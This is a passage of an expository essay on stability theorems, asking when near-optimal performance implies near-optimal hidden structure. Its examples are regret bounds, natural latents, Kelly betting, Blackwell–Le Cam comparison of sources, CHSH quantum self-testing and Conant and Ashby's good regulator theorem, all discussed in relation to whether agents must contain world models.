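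A stability theorem can instead show that every near-optimal object is close to one of several structures. A problem is *t-stable* if t structures are enough. Mubayi and Pikhurko each defined this more than a decade before Liu and Mubayi's paper, but no known example needed t larger than 1. Liu and Mubayi prove that their example needs exactly 2.

Optimal behaviour often isn't unique either. If a robot passes ten forks where left and right are equally good, it has 1,024 optimal routes, and low regret doesn't distinguish between them. This is fairly harmless for behaviour, because tossing a coin between two optimal routes is also optimal. The optimal visit frequencies therefore form one flat face of the polyhedron, and Hoffman's bound limits the distance from near-optimal frequencies to the nearest point on that face. Internal structures don't mix this easily, so a theorem about agent structure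 might have to conclude that a near-optimal system is close to a planner, a giant table, or something nobody has thought of yet. That would be enough for someone who wants to know whether the system has a world model, provided that every structure on the list has one.

### Near-ties

The repair robot with options at 0.8 and 0.79 could choose wrongly every time with little regret, and the problem is worse when the options are closer. If the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, always picking the worse one gives a regret of only about 0.4%, so a regret below 1% is compatible with any way of choosing between them. To keep the probability of a wrong choice below 10%, the regret has to be below 0.04%, which is also hard to check. The best and worst policies differ by 0.002 in success rate, and a tester needs about 250,000 trials to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

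The same problem arises in tasks with many steps, and the linear program over visit frequencies makes it easy to see where. For a task with a fixed number of steps, the program's variables are the probabilities d(t, s, a) that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) states that a policy within ε of the best value gives a solution of the linear program within ε of the optimum, and vice versa.

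Now let Δ(t, s, a) be the cost of an action, meaning how much the best achievable expected reward drops if the agent takes action a in state s at step t and acts optimally afterwards. The cost is zero for the best actions and positive for all others. Costs add up over the steps, so

V* − V = Σ d(t, s, a) · Δ(t, s, a),

where V is the policy's value and V* the best possible. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) uses the corresponding sum for tasks that go on indefinitely with later rewards discounted.

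Let g be the gap, here the smallest positive cost. Every wrong action contributes at least g to the sum, so the expected number of wrong actions is at most (V* − V)/g. The probability of taking any wrong action can't exceed that expected number. Until its first wrong action, the agent does what some optimal policy would have done. So there is an optimal policy whose runs coincide with the agent's except with probability at most (V* − V)/g. This is a proportional bound of the kind Hoffman's theorem guarantees, with an explicit constant. In terms of regret, the constant is V*/g, as it was for the repair robot's single choice.

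Because g is the smallest loss from a mistake anywhere in the task, a single near-tie can make the bound too weak to be useful. Suppose a task has two decisions, where a mistake adds a loss of 0.2 at the first and 0.002 at the second, and an agent's total loss is 0.01. The bound on the expected number of mistakes is 0.01/0.002 = 5, but the agent can make at most two. The sum itself is more informative, because it shows that the agent makes a mistake at the first decision in at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of runs.

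One repair is therefore to count only mistakes that reduce expected value by at least some chosen threshold g. The probability that the agent ever makes such a mistake is at most (V* − V)/g. This bound doesn't cover smaller mistakes, which can still matter to people because two actions with nearly the same chance of success may differ in every other respect. For instance, repairing a machine and fetching an engineer have quite different side effects.

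The other repair is to assume a gap. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) studies how to learn a policy from stored data, and gives a counterexample that depends on a tie between two actions. A positive gap rules out the tie and bounds how often the learned policy disagrees with the optimal one. Nayebi's betting tasks need a margin for much the same reason.

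Such an assumption excludes the decisions that a capable agent is most likely to get wrong. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that an agent working from estimated values is most likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, and that choosing the wrong one then loses little value. Without the assumption, though, no single constant can work for all environments, because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

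The difficulty also arises when we infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) characterize all the rewards under which each of several demonstrators would be within a stated distance of optimal. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. But a reward that is the same for every state and action always stays in it, because it makes all actions equally good and so every demonstrator optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues need further conditions to exclude such rewards.

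### A distance dominated by rare events

Some theorems fail because of how they measure distance. John Wentworth and David Lorell ran into this in 2025 while working on natural latents.

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that explains observations but is not itself directly observed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that it can translate its variables into the other's. Their answer has two conditions, which *approximately deterministic natural latents* illustrates with a die of unknown bias. Let X₁ be the first 1,000 rolls and X₂ the second 1,000. Once we know the bias, the first batch gives no more information about the second, which is *mediation*. Either batch alone gives nearly as much information about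 the bias as both together, which is *redundancy*. A latent variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a *natural latent*.

Natural latents come in two kinds. A *deterministic* one is (nearly) a function of either observable, while a *stochastic* one may contain extra noise. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a bathroom in which the temperature determines both whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If the two change at about the same temperature, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent, because you can't tell the exact temperature from the mirror or your skin. A deterministic natural latent in this example is whether the temperature is above the point where the mirror changes.

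If the conditions hold exactly, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell wanted the approximate version, in which the deterministic latent's errors are at most a constant factor larger than the stochastic one's. They offered a bounty for it in April 2025 and announced their own proof that August.

They measured errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions U and V is

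D(U‖V) = Σ U(x) ln(U(x)/V(x)).

For redundancy, this is the information one observable adds about the latent when the other is already known. The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma considers a new value of the latent, drawn at random from its distribution given one observable, say X₁. Since the draw uses only X₁, the other observable adds no information about the new value once X₁ is known, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. According to the lemma, the other redundancy error is at most nine times the original bound.

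The lemma is false. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen say they spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found the flaw. The proof scaled all the errors down, then replaced the divergence with Euclidean distance, which approximates it when two distributions are close. But the approximation needs the *ratio* of the probabilities to be close to 1, and scaling p and q to zp and zq leaves their ratio unchanged, even as z shrinks and their difference goes to zero. Harwood and Gillen posted a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and others soon followed in which it grew without limit, so the lemma fails whatever constant is chosen.

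One outcome that almost never happens can dominate the divergence, much as a very thin spike can put a body far from a ball. Suppose that U gives some outcome a probability of 1%, while V gives it 10⁻¹⁰. Then D(U‖V) is about 0.17. If V gives it 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, D(U‖V) is about 2.25, although V has hardly changed. The reverse divergence, D(V‖U), is about 0.01 in both cases.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (U + V)/2:

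JS(U, V) = ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0035 in both cases above, and it can never exceed ln 2. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. The square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not obey this inequality.

Lorell proved the lemma for this divergence at the end of October 2025, mainly using the triangle inequality. Let P be the original distribution, Q the result of resampling the latent from X₁, S the result of resampling it from X₂, and R the result of resampling it from X₁ and then from X₂. If the redundancy errors of P are ε₁ and ε₂, then Q is at distance √ε₁ from P, and S is at distance √ε₂ from P. The same averaging turns P into S and Q into R, and averaging can't increase the distance between two distributions, so R and S are at most √ε₁ apart. By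 the triangle inequality through P and S, Q and R are therefore at most 2√ε₁ + √ε₂ apart. The remaining error of the resampled latent is the square of the distance between Q and R. When the two original errors are equal, the remaining error is at most nine times either of them, the same constant as in the failed lemma.

The bigger theorem that Wentworth and Lorell had wanted the lemma for is true with errors in the original Kullback–Leibler form, even though the lemma is false under that divergence. In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof of the theorem, *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Readers soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. The true value is probably much smaller. Harwood and Gillen found no ratio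 much above 1.82 in numerical searches, and a later lower bound is 1.948.

Another theorem they had hoped for is false. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two agents can have completely different natural latents even when their predictions differ only slightly in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let X₁ and X₂ each be a million random bits. In one distribution, X₂ is a copy of X₁, so the natural latent is the whole million-bit string. In the other, they are independent, so the natural latent is a constant. Suppose each agent believes a mixture of the two distributions, with one agent giving independence a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the other giving copying that weight. The divergence between the agents is at most 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits by which their latents differ.

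For decision problems, a bound on regret doesn't generally imply a bound on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Consider an agent whose world model treats a one-in-a-million accident as impossible. The model's divergence from the truth is infinite, but ignoring the accident lowers the agent's chance of success by at most one in a million. A theorem that starts from regret can at most bound a distance that weights errors by how often they matter, as Jensen–Shannon roughly does, and that bound would do little to reassure anyone worried about the accident.

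Gambling is an exception. If a gambler spreads all her money over the possible outcomes in proportion to her beliefs, her long-run growth rate falls short of the optimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her beliefs from the truth, so a bound on the shortfall also bounds the divergence. If she bets nothing on an outcome that eventually happens, she loses everything.

### Performance far from the optimum

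A stability theorem starts from an object that is almost optimal. Mathematicians informally call this the 99% regime, and contrast it with the 1% regime, where the object is much better than a typical one but still far from optimal. In the 1% regime, we can't expect the object to be close to an optimal one, but we can sometimes prove that part of it is structured.

Sets of bit strings show the difference. Adding two strings of n bits means adding the bits in each position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so any string added to itself gives zero. For a set A of strings, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A, and the doubling constant is K = |A + A|/|A|. K is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when A is a subspace (a set containing zero and closed under addition) or a shifted copy of one. A set of a million strings with no pattern would typically have K around 500,000.

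In the 99% regime there is a stability theorem with a very short proof. Suppose K < 3/2, and let x = a + b be any element of A + A. The shifted sets A + a and A + b both lie in A + A, so they overlap in at least 2|A| − |A + A| elements, which is more than half of |A|. So more than half the members of A stay in A when we add x to them, and the same is true for any other element y of A + A. Some c in A therefore has both c + x and c + y in A, and the sum of these two is x + y. Hence A + A is closed under addition and is a subspace. A shifted copy of it contains A and at most (K − 1)|A| other elements, a bound that is linear in K − 1 with constant 1. If K is 1.01, adding strings numbering at most 1% of A's size turns A into a shifted subspace.

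This argument stops working at K = 3/2, and sets with larger K are more varied. A random tenth of a large subspace has K = 10. A union of 20 shifted copies of one small subspace has nearly the same K (191/20 = 9.55) if the shifts are unrelated. The first set is spread thinly through one large subspace, while the second completely fills 20 small shifted ones, so neither is close to a single shifted subspace.

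Katalin Marton conjectured that all such sets nevertheless have a good deal of structure, and Gowers, Green and colleagues proved it in *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023). The result, also called the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, says that if |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then there is a subspace V, no larger than A, such that at most 2K^C shifted copies of V cover A. Their proof had C = 12, and *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F_2^n* (2024) lowered it to 9. The four mathematicians who proved the conjecture also extended the theorem beyond bit strings in *Marton's Conjecture in abelian groups with bounded torsion* (2024).

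Since these copies cover A, at least one of them must contain at least a fraction 1/(2K⁹) of it. For K = 2 that is one element in 1,024. For K = 10 it is one in two billion, so the bound gives no information about a set with fewer than two billion elements. But it is still far better than Ruzsa's original bound, which allowed 2K²·2^(K⁴) copies, a number with more than 3,000 digits when K = 10.

Conversely, if r shifted copies of a subspace no larger than A cover A, then K is at most r(r − 1)/2 + 1, because the sum of any two copies is a single shifted copy. Weak performance and partial structure therefore imply each other, with only a polynomial loss in each direction.

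Something similar happens with agents, at least in a very simple task. Suppose a safe has a random six-digit code and the agent has one try. An agent that opens it 1% of the time has a regret of 99% compared with one that knows the code, so a stability theorem has nothing useful to offer. But a blind guess works only once in a million tries. Let p be the agent's success rate and q = 10⁻⁶ the rate for blind guessing. By a standard result in information theory, the guess must carry at least

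p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits of information about the code, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. For p = 1% this comes to 0.12 bits, out of the 19.9 bits in the whole code. For p = 99% it comes to 19.65 bits.

An agent that opens the safe 99% of the time must know nearly everything about the code, but very different agents can open it 1% of the time. One might have seen the code on 1% of occasions and know nothing the rest of the time, which averages 0.2 bits of information. Another might always have narrowed the code down to 100 candidates, which takes 13.3 bits.

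## Near-optimal performance as evidence of hidden structure

Someone who watches an agent open the safe 99% of the time can conclude, without looking inside the agent, that it has nearly the whole code. Mathematicians and physicists have proved similar results for much more complex tasks. The results below concern a gambler's probabilities, the information in a test result, and the physical state of two quantum devices.

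### A gambler's stakes

In 1956 John Kelly asked how a gambler should bet on a long series of races to make her money grow as fast as possible. Horse x wins each race with probability p(x), and the bookmaker returns o(x) pounds for every pound on the winner. Before each race the gambler divides all her wealth among the horses, putting a fraction b(x) on horse x. If x wins, her new wealth is her old wealth times b(x)·o(x). Over many races these factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and by the law of large numbers the average logarithm per race approaches the growth rate

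W(b) = Σ p(x) ln(b(x)·o(x)).

A second gambler stakes in proportion to the true probabilities, so that b = p. When we subtract the first gambler's growth rate from the second's, the odds cancel:

W(p) − W(b) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/b(x)) = D(p‖b).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖b), which is zero when b = p and positive otherwise. So proportional stakes are the only optimum, and the deficit of any other stakes is exactly D(p‖b).

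For the distance, take ‖p − b‖₁, the sum of |p(x) − b(x)| over all the horses. Pinsker's inequality bounds it at a square-root rate:

‖p − b‖₁ ≤ √(2D(p‖b)).

Suppose two horses win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the gambler puts half her money on each. Her loss is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.0201 nats per race (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Pinsker's inequality then implies that her stakes are at most 0.2007 from the true probabilities, and the actual distance is 0.2.

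To prove the bound for two horses, let p be the first horse's probability and b the stake on it. As b moves away from p, the divergence grows at the rate |b − p|/(b(1 − b)), which is at least 4|b − p| because b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(b − p)², which is half the square of the distance 2|b − p|. With more horses, treat all those with p(x) > b(x) as one horse and the rest as another. This leaves the distance unchanged and can't increase the divergence. The bound is so tight in the example because b(1 − b) is almost 1/4 there. If the first horse instead has a 1% chance and the gambler stakes 2% on it, the bound on the distance is 0.079, about four times the true value.

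This proves Kwa's candidate theorem about Kelly betting, at least in this model. A gambler whose stakes are at distance ε from Kelly's almost surely falls behind the Kelly bettor in the long run, at a rate of at least ε²/2 nats per race. The gap can take a while to notice. In the example, the Kelly bettor typically has about 7.5 times as much money as the other gambler after 100 races, but still has a roughly 18% chance of being behind.

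The theorem doesn't have to ignore any differences between strategies, because no two ways of betting are equivalent in Kelly's model. *Adaptive strategy in Kelly's horse races model* (2022) specifies that the gambler invests all her capital in every race and bets on every horse. If she could keep some cash, two different strategies could be equivalent. In a two-horse race where the bookmaker doubles the money bet on the winner, staking 20% on the first horse and keeping 80% has the same result as staking 60% on the first and 40% on the second: her wealth grows by 20% if the first horse wins and shrinks by 20% if it loses. A stability theorem for this version would have to treat the two strategies as the same.

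If the bookmaker also takes a cut, an observer can learn much less from the stakes. Suppose he returns £1.82 for each pound bet on the winning horse. A bet then has a positive expected profit only if the horse's chance is above about 55%, so a gambler who thinks the first horse's chance is anywhere between 45% and 55% does best not to bet. An observer who sees her not betting learns only that her estimate is in that range.

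The theorem also assumes that the gambler wants the fastest long-run growth. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) points out that over a finite number of races she faces a trade-off between growth and the probability of success. A cautious gambler who knows that the first horse's chance is 0.6 might stake only 10% of her wealth on it and keep the rest, which is equivalent to staking 55% on the first horse and 45% on the second. Her loss in growth would look like the result of a slight mistake about the probabilities. The same paper notes that in Kelly's original set-up the gambler knows the true probabilities, so reading her stakes as estimates is already an interpretation.

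Near-optimal stakes do encode near-correct probabilities, in the sense that anyone can read them off. But the gambler needn't have worked them out. If the bookmaker takes no cut, we can treat r(x) = 1/o(x) as his own estimate of the probabilities, and then

W(b) = D(p‖r) − D(p‖b).

According to *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), the gambler makes money if she knows the probabilities better than the bookmaker does. A gambler who copies the odds breaks even. If the odds are accurate, her deficit is tiny, but her stakes reflect only the bookmaker's knowledge. Successful professionals also copy a little. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of decisions, Bill Benter bet on Hong Kong races using a computer model, which he improved by mixing in the probabilities implied by the public's bets.

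The growth of a gambler's wealth can also reveal that she has information she isn't supposed to have. *KellyBench* recounts Kelly's result that a tip raises the maximum growth rate by exactly the tip's mutual information with the winner. Conversely, if her wealth keeps growing 0.1 nats per race faster than the best uninformed gambler's, her stakes must carry at least 0.1 nats of information about each winner, on average. A bookmaker can therefore establish that she has a source without identifying it.

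### Imitating a better source

A gambler who has to bet on every horse reveals a whole probability distribution. Most decisions reveal less. In Nayebi's betting tasks, for example, a choice shows only which side of a threshold a probability lies on. An observer therefore needs to see many different decisions, and a classical theorem from statistics describes what follows from observing performance on all of them.

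A *source* here is anything that produces an output whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. For example, a medical test is a source, and the state is whether the patient is sick. Suppose test A gives the right result for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, and test B does so for 80% of each. Anyone who has test A can imitate test B by reversing A's result with probability 1/8, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. So test A is at least as useful as test B for any purpose.

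The converse also holds, by the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem. A decision problem consists of a set of actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and prior probabilities for the states. If source P allows at least as high an expected payoff as source Q in every decision problem, then some fixed, possibly random procedure turns P's output into output with exactly the same distribution as Q's in every state. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, traces the question to work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman in 1949 and by Blackwell in the early 1950s.

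Most pairs of sources don't satisfy the premise. Suppose test C is positive for every sick patient but also for half of the healthy ones, and a doctor wants to classify as many patients correctly as possible. If half the patients are sick, test A gets 90% right and test C only 75%. If 90% are sick, test A still gets 90% right, but test C gets 95%. Neither test is better for every purpose, and neither can imitate the other exactly. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) states that "any decision problem can witness a failure" of Blackwell's condition.

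Lucien Le Cam made the comparison quantitative. The *deficiency* of P relative to Q is the error of the best possible imitation,

δ(P, Q) = min over procedures K of the max over states θ of TV(K(P_θ), Q_θ),

where P_θ and Q_θ are the distributions of the two outputs in state θ. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, which is half the distance in Pinsker's inequality. Le Cam's randomization criterion states that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, the deficiency is at most ε exactly when P does at most ε worse than Q in every decision problem.

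Here the deficit is the largest amount by which P falls short of Q in any decision problem, and the distance is the deficiency. They are equal, so the rate is linear with a constant of 1. For the medical tests, the best way to imitate C with A is to report every positive as positive and toss a coin for every negative. The imitation is positive for 95% of the sick and 55% of the healthy, while C is positive for 100% and 50%, so the error is 0.05. No procedure does better, because C is 5 percentage points more accurate than A when 90% of patients are sick. The best imitation of A with C has an error of about 0.23.

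One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose a procedure imitates Q's output to within ε. People can then apply to the imitation any rule they would apply to Q's output. This changes the probability of any event by at most ε, so if payoffs are between 0 and 1, their average payoff falls by at most ε.

The harder half is deriving a procedure from performance. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a short proof for fixed prior probabilities, and the same idea works when they can vary. The argument uses a game in which one player chooses a procedure K for imitating Q. The opponent chooses a decision problem whose actions are Q's possible outputs, and tries to make K earn less than Q. By assumption, for each such problem some K loses at most ε relative to Q. The minimax theorem then guarantees a single K that loses at most ε on all of them. For each state, one of these problems fixes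 that state and gives a reward of 1 for exactly those outputs that K produces less often than Q does. K's loss on this problem is its total variation error in that state, so the error is at most ε in every state, and K is the required procedure.

The inference depends on the phrase "every decision problem". If one forecast covers only whether it will rain tomorrow and another also covers the temperature, they are equally good for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but nobody can recover the temperature from the first. Perfect performance on the umbrella problem is therefore no evidence that a forecast includes the temperature. The proof uses only problems in which the actions are Q's possible outputs, so we can leave out many others. But for each way an imitation could go wrong, the remaining problems must include one that penalizes it.

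The prior probabilities must vary too. If they are the same in every decision problem, van Rooyen's version of the theorem guarantees only that the imitation is accurate on average over the states, because the deficit is also an average over them. With ε = 0.01, it guarantees nothing about how well the procedure imitates Q in a state whose prior probability is 1% or less.

The theorem ignores how a source presents its information. A test that prints "yes" or "no" is equivalent to one that prints "1" or "0", and adding a random serial number to each result does not change this. *Complementary Information Sources* notes that replacing either source with an equivalent one leaves the deficiency unchanged. So the theorem can show that an output contains some information, but not what form the information takes. If we regard an agent's memory as a source of information about what it has observed,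 good decisions of every kind would show that the memory retains the observations, while good decisions of one kind would show only that it retains what those decisions need.

### Two quantum devices

A theorem in physics goes further and identifies the inner workings of a device, apart from harmless differences. It concerns a game named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who in 1969 introduced the experiment it is based on.

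In the CHSH game, a referee sends one random bit to each of two devices, which cannot communicate. Each device answers with a bit. If both devices receive a 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer.

Devices that always answer 0 win for three of the four possible pairs of questions, so they win 75% of the time. Ordinary devices can't do better. To win for all three pairs that include a 0, they must give the same answer to every question, so they lose when both questions are 1. Agreeing on a random plan in advance doesn't help, because it only averages over fixed plans.

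Quantum devices can win more often by sharing two entangled particles. Suppose they share photons in a maximally entangled state, so that polarization measurements at angles differing by d agree with probability cos² d. The first device measures at 0° if its question is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. The second measures at 22.5° if its question is 0 and at −22.5° if it is 1. For three of the four pairs of questions, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the answers agree with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85.4%. When both questions are 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, and the answers *disagree* with the same probability. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that no quantum strategy wins more often.

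By the early 1990s, several physicists had proved that devices that win with exactly this probability must share a maximally entangled pair and make the ideal measurements on it. Mayers and Yao introduced the term *self-testing* for inferring a device's physics from its answers alone. But as *The device-independent outlook on quantum physics* (2013) remarks, no real experiment reaches the exact optimum, so self-testing is useless in practice without a robust version.

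Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani (2012), in *A classical leash for a quantum system*, proved that if the devices' chance of winning is within ε of the limit, then their shared state is within a constant times √ε of a maximally entangled pair, in the usual distance between quantum state vectors, and their measurements are similarly close to the ideal ones. The square-root rate is the best possible, because changing the ideal state or measurements by a small amount δ generally lowers the chance of winning only by an amount of order δ².

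The theorem has to ignore two kinds of difference, which *Self-testing of quantum systems* (Šupić and Bowles, 2019) explains. One is a change of description within either device. Rotating a photon and its detector together changes no probability, and a device may spread its half of the entangled state over several particles. The other is the presence of extra particles that the measurements don't touch, whose state physicists call a junk state. A device might contain a million of them and still give the same answers.

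### From a score to a state

The proof is another case of recording the slack. Let A₀ and A₁ be the first device's two measurements, and B₀ and B₁ the second's. Quantum theory represents each as an operator, and if we call the two outcomes +1 and −1, each operator's square is 1. The CHSH score is the average value of

S = A₀B₀ + A₁B₀ + A₀B₁ − A₁B₁.

A winning probability w corresponds to a score of 8w − 4, so the ordinary limit of 75% is a score of 2, and the quantum limit is 2√2, about 2.83. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

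2√2 − S = (1/√2)·[((A₀ + A₁)/√2 − B₀)² + ((A₀ − A₁)/√2 − B₁)²].

The average of a square is never negative, so the score can't exceed 2√2, which is Tsirelson's limit. If the score is 2√2 − s, the averages of the two squares add up to √2·s. So B₀ acts on the shared state in almost the same way as (A₀ + A₁)/√2, and B₁ in almost the same way as (A₀ − A₁)/√2. The errors are of order √s, which is where the square root comes from.

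The next step is to find a qubit, the simplest kind of quantum system, in each device. Because A₀² = A₁² = 1,

(A₀ + A₁)(A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₁)(A₀ + A₁) = 2A₀² − 2A₁² = 0.

B₀ and B₁ nearly match these combinations on the shared state, so B₀B₁ nearly equals −B₁B₀ there. By symmetry, the same is true of A₀ and A₁. Two measurements related in this way behave like measurements of a photon's polarization at 0° and 45°, where knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the other.

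Finally, we can use these operators to build a procedure that each device could use to move its qubit into a fresh storage location. If both devices did this, the two locations would hold nearly a maximally entangled pair. Even if nobody carries out the procedure, its existence shows that the devices already held such a pair in some form.

The first explicit constants were very poor. McKague, Yang and Scarani (2012), in *Robust self-testing of the singlet*, call their own bound "rather loose". It guarantees a fidelity of only about 20% when the score is one ten-thousandth below the maximum. Fidelity measures how well the state matches the ideal one, with 1 for a perfect match, and devices with no entanglement at all can reach ½. Kaniewski (2016), in *Analytic and nearly optimal self-testing bounds*, proved a far better bound, in which the fidelity F satisfies

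F ≥ ½ + ½·(S − S*)/(2√2 − S*), where S* ≈ 2.11.

The guaranteed fidelity F falls in proportion to the deficit. This is consistent with the square-root rate, because the distance between states is at most √(1 − F).

Kaniewski applied the bound to experiments that had recently reached scores of about 2.4, which means winning 80% of the time. At that score, the bound guarantees a fidelity of at least 0.70, whereas the best earlier method guaranteed only 0.53. No theorem could guarantee much more, because devices that use an ideal pair on some occasions and an unentangled pair on the others can score 2.4 with a fidelity of at most 0.74.

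The guarantee disappears at lower scores. Any score above 2 proves that the devices share some entanglement. But *Robust self-testing of two-qubit states* (2019) constructs a state with a score of about 2.0014 from which the devices can't extract a maximally entangled pair with a fidelity above ½, the value they could reach without entanglement. So a score between 2 and some threshold no higher than 2.11 is better than any ordinary strategy can achieve, but it doesn't guarantee that the devices' strategy is close to the optimal one.

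Other games need their own proofs, and the exact theorem has to come before the robust one. *Robust self-testing with CHSH mod 3* (2026) gives the first proof of the maximum quantum score for a larger version of CHSH that uses arithmetic modulo 3, then uses that result to derive a robust self-test.

### Why the devices must be apart

According to Šupić and Bowles, most self-testing results assume that quantum theory describes the experiment correctly and that the two laboratories are separate and can't communicate. They also assume that the referee chooses the questions independently of everything inside the devices, and that every round is physically the same and independent of the others.

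The result depends heavily on the two devices being separated. If the first device could send its question to the second, the second could change its answer whenever the game required it, and the pair could win every time with no quantum parts. In the proof, separation means that each A commutes with each B, so the order in which the two devices measure makes no difference. The identity for 2√2 − S requires this commutation.

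Self-testing therefore can't work for a single device that sees every question. The device could contain an ordinary computer that calculates the probabilities of a quantum system and produces random answers to match. For this reason, Reichardt and colleagues call it impossible to command a single black box. The same objection applies to inferring an agent's structure from its behaviour, with a giant lookup table in place of the simulating computer.

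The assumption that all rounds are alike matters less, because Reichardt and colleagues extended their theorem to long series of games between devices that may remember earlier rounds and change their strategy. If the devices reliably win nearly as often as quantum theory allows, they must share many nearly independent entangled pairs at the start of most randomly chosen blocks of games, and use them one at a time. This much control lets a referee with only an ordinary computer direct the two devices through any quantum computation and check that they have done it.

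More recently, cryptographers have found a substitute for physical separation that lets a referee play both halves of the game with a single device. *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games* (2025) explains that if the referee simply asked one question and then the other, the device would know the first question when it answered the second. In a "compiled" game, the referee encrypts the first question so that the device can calculate an answer without decrypting it. As long as the device can't break the encryption, it can't use the first question to coordinate its answers.

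*Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) extends the guarantees to games with any number of players. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) uses the approach to let an ordinary computer check the work of a single quantum computer. So a tester can learn about the inside of a single black box if the flow of information within it is reliably limited.

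### What an agent theorem would need

Each of these theorems starts with a description of the possible internal structures. Kelly's gambler has a list of stakes, and Blackwell's sources have output probabilities for each state. In quantum theory, any pair of separate devices consists of a shared state and some measurements, so the self-testing theorem only has to identify them. But no accepted theory describes every system as some kind of world model, goal and planner, so a theorem about agent structure would also have to show that these parts exist.

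The tests also have to penalize every relevant error. The gambler's wealth grows more slowly if she misjudges any horse's chances, and each flaw in an imitation hurts performance on at least one decision problem. The referee in the CHSH game chooses the questions at random, so the devices can't prepare for only some of them. But an agent with a single fixed goal can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect that goal and still perform just as well.

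Even rich tests are not enough if there is an easy way to pass them without the structure. Separating the players excludes the easy ways of winning the CHSH game. Altair's cap on description length is meant to do the same for agents, but nobody has shown that it excludes everything that lacks agent structure.

The deficit can also be hard to measure in practice. The limit of 85.4% follows from quantum theory and is the same for all devices, so a referee can calculate any pair's shortfall from its score alone. But a gambler's best growth rate depends on the true probabilities, and an agent's best performance depends on its environment. A tester who doesn't already understand the environment may be able to measure how well an agent does, but not how close that is to the optimum.

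## Exact theorems on regulators and their approximate versions

The best-known theorem linking good control to having a model comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis with *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A brain that keeps an animal alive is a regulator, so if every good regulator has to be a model, the brain has to be one too. Their theorem is much weaker than the paper's title, but it has an approximate version with a short proof. A similar principle in control theory has a more interesting conclusion, but its obvious approximate version is false.

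### The good regulator theorem

A system is in a random state S. The regulator sees the state and responds with an action R, perhaps at random, and the two together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if it is like a coin toss. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

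Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a thermostat can heat, do nothing or cool. The room is comfortable if the thermostat heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, and any other choice leaves it too warm or too cold. A thermostat that always chooses correctly has an outcome entropy of 0. If it tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat or do nothing, the room is comfortable 5/6 of the time and too cold 1/6 of the time, and the entropy is 0.65 bits.

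The main step of the proof shows that an optimal regulator never randomizes between actions with different outcomes. Suppose that in some state it sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b, and that a is at least as common as b overall. If it always produced a in that state, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the original regulator wasn't optimal.

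An optimal regulator can still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex" and exclude it. In the simplest optimal regulator, the action R is therefore a function of the state S, written R = h(S). The theorem proves only this, and h is what they mean by a model.

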